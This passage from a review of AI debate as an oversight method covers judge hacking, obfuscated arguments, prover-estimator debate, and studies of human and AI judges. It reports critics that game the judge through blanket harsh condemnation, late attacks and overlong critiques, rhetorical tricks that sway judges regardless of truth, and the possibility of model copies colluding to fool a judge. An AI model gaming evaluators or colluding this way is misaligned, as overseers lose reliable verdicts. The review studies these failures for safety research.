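The judge's verdicts got worse even as the answers improved. In the longer debates, where the critic spoke twice, the weak judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps. The stronger judge's accuracy also fell, but more slowly. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates it also learned to sound agreeable at first and save its attack for the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

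A solver can improve even when the judge rejects most of its correct work, because the training compares eight attempts at the same problem and rewards each attempt that beats the group's average.

| Stage | Judge approves correct solutions | Judge approves wrong solutions | Judge accuracy | Average advantage of a correct solution over the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns | 80% | 40% | 70% | +0.20 |
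| After the critic learns | 10% | 2% | 54% | +0.04 |

The judge now does little better than chance, but correct solutions still receive a higher reward than wrong ones. Training therefore still favours correct answers, though only a fifth as strongly. This effect would disappear if the critic became so effective that the judge approved correct and wrong solutions equally rarely.

The evidence from this experiment is thin. The results come from one set of runs with a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the solver without a critic. Answers also kept improving without a critic, whereas in Kenton and colleagues' experiment they eventually got worse. A typical run lasted only about 100 steps, which may have been too short for a decline to appear.

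### Why the critic needed a word limit

The two experiments agree more than their results suggest, because Kenton and colleagues' critic behaved like the other experiment's critic when it had no word limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem. The judge favoured long critiques, as AI judges often do. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

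They still think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. One reason is that the critic gets more reward whenever the judge's approval drops, even if the solution is correct. The critic also reads the solution before writing, so it can tailor its attack, while the solver has to prepare for any attack. And because the judge never changes, players can keep exploiting a weakness once they find it.

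A word limit removes one of these weaknesses, but it may leave the critic too little space to explain a subtle mistake, and the judge may then approve a wrong answer. The limit also did not make the critic honest. At 150 words, the critic was already more aggressive than at lower limits and sometimes dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy held up.

Wells and colleagues suggest two other rules, one that would penalise the critic heavily if the solver could show that a criticism was unfounded, and one that would have both sides write their final statements at the same time. A panel of several judges is another possibility, but it would help less if its members all had the same bias, such as a preference for long critiques. Carro and colleagues, whose 2026 study tests such panels, describe judge hacking as an open problem for debate training.

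Kenton and colleagues are not especially worried about a dishonest critic, because they plan to discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer when the model goes into use. The critic's lies would not matter if they led the solver to give better answers. But this reasoning fails if people also want to rely on the judge's verdicts, for example to check answers after training. It also assumes that the solver and critic remain opponents, but if a model already had aims of its own, its two copies could cooperate to fool the judge.

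### Whose persuasiveness improved?

In the reading debates, both sides had the same task, so a single rating could describe a debater's skill. In these experiments, the solver and the critic had different tasks, and becoming more persuasive had different effects in the two roles.

Kenton and colleagues measured this by matching solvers against critics from slightly earlier or later in training, because both players change at once and a win rate against the current opponent would not show progress. Against a fixed critic, the solver won more often until training was about 40% complete. Its accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the same time. Until then, solvers that won more often were also better at mathematics, which matches what Khan and colleagues found when they selected arguments.

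Without a critic, the solver's answers improved at first, but approval of them kept rising after their accuracy had begun to fall. When the critic had unlimited space, its growing persuasiveness made the judge's verdicts unreliable.

More persuasive debaters therefore made judges more accurate only when both sides' misleading tactics were limited. A critic had to expose the solver's tricks, and rules had to make the critic's unfounded attacks less effective. Choosing among 16 drafts gave both sides little room for such tactics, but strong training removes that limit.

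### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

All of this concerns judges that make mistakes. Debate can also fail with a perfectly careful judge if the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but cannot point to the flaw. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

In the prime-counting example of Irving and colleagues, Bob wins the debate by naming the half of the range in which Alice's count is false, so the debate can fail if he can't count the primes himself. Barnes and Christiano give an example in which Bob can't do the necessary calculation. RSA-2048 is a number of more than 600 digits made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test can prove that it has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time.

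A dishonest debater could claim that the number has no factors, split the range of possible factors into two and say that neither part contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but identifying which would require progress towards factoring the number. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range for as long as the debate lasts.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and only one is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will find the flaw just 2% of the time. In the other 98% of debates, the argument will look identical to an honest one of the same length, which would pass every check. The dishonest debater can also accuse the honest one of hiding an error in its proof, without saying where.

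Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust arguments like the factoring example, so that example itself would not cause much trouble. They took the problem seriously because it appeared in debates between people about physics. Their debaters could construct such an argument for every question they were studying, and the researchers found no obvious way to tell it from an honest one. Honest arguments could also be long, because experts often know an answer through experience, and explaining it to a layperson in small steps can produce dozens of claims that all have to be true.

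If such arguments are common, greater skill could help the wrong side more than the right one. A better debater could build a longer and more plausible argument around a hidden flaw, while its equally skilled opponent could still say only that something must be wrong. The debates about stories and competition problems provide little evidence about this danger because the arguments in both were short.

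### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side does not have to find the flaw. A prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator says how likely each of them is to be true. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be correct.
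2. The prover breaks the current claim into a few smaller claims that together support it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover says whether the estimator's previous estimate was too high, too low or about right, and chooses a smaller claim for the next round.
5. In the last round, the judge checks a single claim directly.

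In each round, the prover's average reward is

weight × direction × (new probability − previous estimate).

The direction is +1 if the prover said the previous estimate was too low and −1 if the prover said it was too high. The new probability is the one the estimator's latest figures imply for the same claim. In the last round, it is what the judge decides. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also earns an initial reward, which is larger when the estimator considers the prover's answer likely.

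Suppose a dishonest prover makes an argument that depends on four claims all being true, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each claim a 75% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. The prover then has to bet against one of those estimates. If it bets that 75% is too low for one claim and the judge checks that claim, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time, so on average it gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

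The estimator can treat an honest prover the same way, giving each of four true claims a 75% chance of being true, as if one of them were false. But every claim the judge checks will turn out to be true, so the honest prover gains 0.25 each time. With 100 necessary claims, the estimator could give each a 99% chance of being true, and the honest prover would gain only 0.01 per check.

The protocol therefore needs honest arguments that do not depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if changing the probability of each smaller claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. A chain of 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100. In their example of a more stable argument, two thirds of studies have found a drug effective. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number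 of studies.

Under this condition, an honest prover can provably always secure a positive average reward. Some estimator can also provably keep a dishonest prover's reward down without vastly more computing power, even when the dishonest argument is unstable. If the only honest arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them, so it may lose true answers, but it does not reward false ones.

The computation required still depends heavily on the number of rounds and the number of smaller claims in each round. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Ten rounds would require about 1,000 debates if ρ is 2 and about a million if ρ is 4.

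Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a suitable estimator exists, but their construction uses the true answers and would take an impractical amount of computation. Training would have to find such an estimator by itself. The original main theorem also defined stability incorrectly, an error the researchers corrected in a version dated July 2026.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented *Prover-Estimator Debate* to other AI safety researchers, Barnes praised the technical work but said that the protocol does not solve the original examples. The aim had been to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and this protocol rejects both if they are unstable. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is, and added that the guarantee needs the two sides to have similar knowledge, so it would not hold against a much stronger prover.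 The protocol also does not protect against a judge's consistent bias, since a person or model still has to check the last claim.

### Small models barely learned the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters this way, using the same reading test as the earlier debate experiments. The prover split a claim such as "this is the correct answer" into smaller claims about the story, and a more capable model checked the last one.

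The estimator was trained to minimize its squared error, (y − p)², where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and p is the estimator's probability that the claim is true. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. The prover was trained by reinforcement learning, but less often, so that the estimator had time to adapt to it.

Neither the estimator nor the prover made clear progress. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors fluctuated without steadily declining. The smallest prover hardly changed from its starting model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Larger models did not fix this, and the 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

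Guan and Hou attribute the failure to the theory's assumptions. The estimator's probabilities were unreliable, and the prover did not learn to exploit this. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%. The model that checked the final claims was also inconsistent, which made it harder for either player to learn.

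They argue that the trouble comes from the mismatch between the theory and this kind of training, not just from scale. Their results cannot establish that, since they themselves list their models' small size among the likely causes. Their abstract also says that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed.

The experiment did not measure obfuscation, and Guan and Hou say it does not refute the protocol. They recommend first checking that the judge's verdicts are consistent and that the prover's smaller claims make sense, then training the estimator by itself, and only then testing arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Until someone runs that last test with more capable models, there will be no experimental evidence on whether this protocol keeps a skilled debater honest.

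## Do human judges benefit as AI judges do?

People have usually judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. It is much less certain that they become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive, because nearly all the evidence for that trend comes from AI judges. In one recent experiment, rhetorical tricks persuaded people to favor the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

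### Short debates that did not help

Parrish and colleagues published two early studies of debate with human judges in 2022, using hard questions from the reading test by Pang and colleagues. The debates lasted one turn in one study and two turns in the other, and neither format made the judges more accurate.

A later experiment with one-turn debates was also discouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 192 people two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5, and half also saw the model's arguments for each answer. People who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The model alone scored 75%, so people would have done at least as well by always accepting its answer.

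In a one-turn debate, neither side can respond to the other. Replies helped AI judges little in earlier experiments, but they may help human judges more. We can't tell from these human studies, because none of them varied only the number of rounds.

### Debates between skilled people

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* tested debate under more favorable conditions. It used the hidden-text setup, and the judge decided when the debate ended. Most of the debaters were also good at arguing. Of the 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, 12 were on New York University's debate team and six were on the research team.

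After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's final score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge continued. A judge who says 50% at once scores −1. One who continues twice and ends up 80% confident in the correct answer scores about −0.42. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for stopping once further rounds are unlikely to help.

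Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human consultant (p = 0.04). The debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for the consultancies. Judges scored −0.89 on average in the debates and −1.24 in the consultancies, where they would have done better by answering 50% at the start.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 as a debater and consultant, again with human judges.

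| Who argued | Judge accuracy, debate | Judge accuracy, consultancy | Judge accuracy when the consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 87% |
| People | 84% | 74% | 60% |

Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one (74%), perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to reveal that the answer was wrong. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

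The table fits the pattern that Khan and colleagues found with AI judges, in which better arguers make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. But judges' accuracy differed too little between GPT-4 and human arguers to rule out chance. People and GPT-4 also differed in more than persuasiveness. In debates, people revealed nearly three times as much new text from the story per round as GPT-4, which often repeated quotations. The researchers added consultancy and the AI debaters only partway through the project, so the conditions also differed in timing and in who took part.

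The mistakes leave room for both debaters and judges to improve. In 46% of the misjudged debates between people, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. A rule requiring a second round would prevent that last mistake. Greater skill would also help debaters arguing for the wrong answer, so the researchers wanted further tests.

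These judges were unusually well prepared because they learned the correct answer after every debate. The two best judged 36 debates between people without a mistake. Khan and colleagues' judges got no feedback and were still ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, so the advantage does not seem to require practice with feedback.

### Judges who already have an opinion

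Someone judging a debate about an unfamiliar story usually starts undecided. In 91% of the debates and consultancies in the 2023 study, the judge's initial probability was between 45% and 55%. People are rarely so undecided at the start of a debate about a public controversy.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles. GPT-4o argued from sources that the researchers supplied, and the judges could ask it questions. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after GPT-4o's arguments.

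| Judges' views | Protocol | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

The paper's abstract reports debate's lead over consultancy as gains of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical ones. Debate itself improved the accuracy of both kinds of judge by about seven points. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical ones more accurate. Among sceptical judges, the lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2), and it shrinks to two points after subtracting each group's starting accuracy.

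In the published version, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change and reported that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The lead was 10 points on COVID-19, so it was presumably closer to 4 on climate.

The consultancy results also show how a lone adviser can be more persuasive when it is right and still leave people no better informed. When a consultant with the right answer contradicted a judge who was wrong, the judge switched 75% of the time. When a consultant with the wrong answer contradicted a judge who was right, the judge switched 51% of the time. Truth had a clear advantage, but judges were right more often than wrong to begin with, so there were more right answers to lose:

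- In 140 sessions, a wrong consultant contradicted a judge who was right, and about 71 right answers were lost.
- In 83 sessions, a right consultant contradicted a judge who was wrong, and about 62 right answers were gained.
- In the other 225 sessions, the consultant agreed with the judge, and about 14 right answers were lost and 17 gained.

That is a net loss of 6 right answers in 448 sessions, or 1.3 points.

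Debate also gave judges a more realistic idea of when they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

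AI judges benefited in much the same way as human judges. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of debates correctly, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers told it to play the part of the human participants and told the debaters whom it was playing. Every type of AI judge did better with debate than with consultancy.

### Where people improved and AI judges did not

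In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues found a larger contrast between human and AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only explored the idea. Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself for three rounds, with no source text to quote. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

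The study includes 507 human judgements across five experimental conditions. Among people who judged a single debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

The 16-point rise probably overstates how much debate helped. The people in the debate condition started below chance, and a group whose first guesses were unlucky would drift back towards 50% just by guessing again. The percentages imply that about 92 people were in that condition. If 92 people answered by tossing coins, there would be about a 9% chance that at least 57.6% of them were right.

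Final accuracy is a fairer comparison, and on that measure the result looks similar to those of other human studies. The table also includes the 2023 experiment, Khan and colleagues' main test, and Rahman and colleagues' test on COVID-19 claims.

| Subject | Debaters and consultants | After consultancy | After debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | −2 |
| Stories | Skilled people | 74% | 84% | +10 |
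| Stories | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | 78% | 88% | +10 |
| COVID-19 | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 70.1% | +10 |
| Science and technology | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% | +9 |

People were about ten points more accurate with debate, except when the original GPT-4 was debating. The similar gains are encouraging, but with such small samples the similarity is partly a coincidence. The rows differ in too many ways to show whether the advantage grows with the debaters' skill.

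Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, most of them less capable than the debaters. These are some of the results for judges given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
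| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The AI judges had much less room to improve because most of them started at around 85% accuracy or higher, probably because they knew many of the facts from training. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the AI judge started at chance. The difference between the studies may depend more on what the judge already knows than on whether it is a person or a machine.

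To give the AI judges room to improve, the researchers also instructed half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Accuracy then rose by about ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, but barely changed for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each judge to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may just have been following its assigned role.

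### Panels of judges

If individual judges have different weaknesses, a panel might be harder to fool. Carro and colleagues grouped people's verdicts and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

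Individual judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, they were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. They were that confident in only 27.6% of cases.

Increasing panels of AI judges from three to seven members did not make them more accurate. Discussion could even lead judges away from the right answer. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy by six points.

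This supports the warning that a panel is little help against judge hacking if all its members share a bias. The mixed panels differed from the others in both their models and their assigned personalities, so it is not yet clear what kind of variety matters.

### Tricks that work for either side

These experiments all measured whether debate helped, but none controlled how the debaters argued. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one debater uses a rhetorical trick.

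They took four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could interpret the evidence as they liked but had instructions not to invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four techniques:

- Anchoring places favourable information early, so that it colours how the judge sees the rest.
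- Verbosity makes the argument longer.
- Fallacies include false dilemmas, hasty generalisations and misrepresentations of the opponent's case.
- Jargon makes an argument sound more technical or legal without adding substance.

The other side's speeches stayed the same. The technique sometimes helped the accuser of the culprit and sometimes the accuser of the innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and received a small bonus if they named the culprit.

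The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone. The experiment gives good evidence that the techniques work as a group, but little evidence about which ones work. The verbosity test also changed more than style, because the longer version included an extra supporting reason.

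A technique like this can raise a debater's win rate without making the judge better informed. Suppose human judges identify the culprit 60% of the time when neither debater uses it, and using it raises either debater's win rate by 8.6 points.

| Who uses the trick | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 60% |
| Only the side with the right answer | 68.6% |
| Only the side with the wrong answer | 51.4% |
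| Both sides, if the effects cancel out | 60% |

A debater that learns the trick will beat its earlier version 58.6% of the time when each argues both sides equally often, a gain of about 60 Elo points. But when both debaters use the trick, as in self-play, the judge is no more accurate than before.

The last row of the table is an assumption because Liu and colleagues never had both sides use a technique in the same debate. Their main analysis also estimates a single shift for both sides, so it does not show whether the techniques helped the wrong side more than the right one.

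The researchers screened the debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged every rewritten debate, and the researchers regenerated it unless at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away. The 8.6-point figure therefore applies to tricks that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and unscreened tricks might have less effect. But best-of-N selection screens arguments in a similar way, and the result shows that some arguments that pass such a screen can sway people for reasons unrelated to the truth.

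Noticing the manipulation may have protected people. Those who correctly identified which side was using a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But only 30% identified that side, and they did so after giving their verdict, so some may have named the side they had already rejected.

People were right 63% of the time when the accuser of the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story, with the correct debater speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories in which the correct debater spoke first may have been easier. If the order did matter, people favoured the first speaker, whereas an AI judge seemed to favour the second in the 2025 debates about moral questions.

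Among the many participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. This fits the reading experiments, where checkable quotations were important. It doesn't prove that telling people to look for physical evidence would help, since more careful readers may do so anyway.

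### The missing test with people

The evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive comes from experiments with AI judges. None of these human studies raised the debaters' persuasiveness step by step and measured people's accuracy at each step. The 2023 experiment compared GPT-4 with skilled people, and Khan and colleagues compared one strong debater with two weaker ones on different questions. Rahman and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues each used debaters of a single strength.

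One likely reason is the number of human judgements an experiment would need. Arnesen and colleagues measured a gain of four percentage points with an AI judge. An experiment would need about 1,600 human judgements at each of two levels of debater to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, from 77% to 81%. Each session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, so 1,600 judgements would take nearly 300 hours. Detecting a six-point difference, like the one between GPT-4 and skilled people in the 2023 study, would still require about 670 judgements per level. That study had 87 debates by GPT-4 and 154 by people.

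The experiment would also need to rate the debaters by people's own verdicts, because people and AI judges seem to find different things persuasive.
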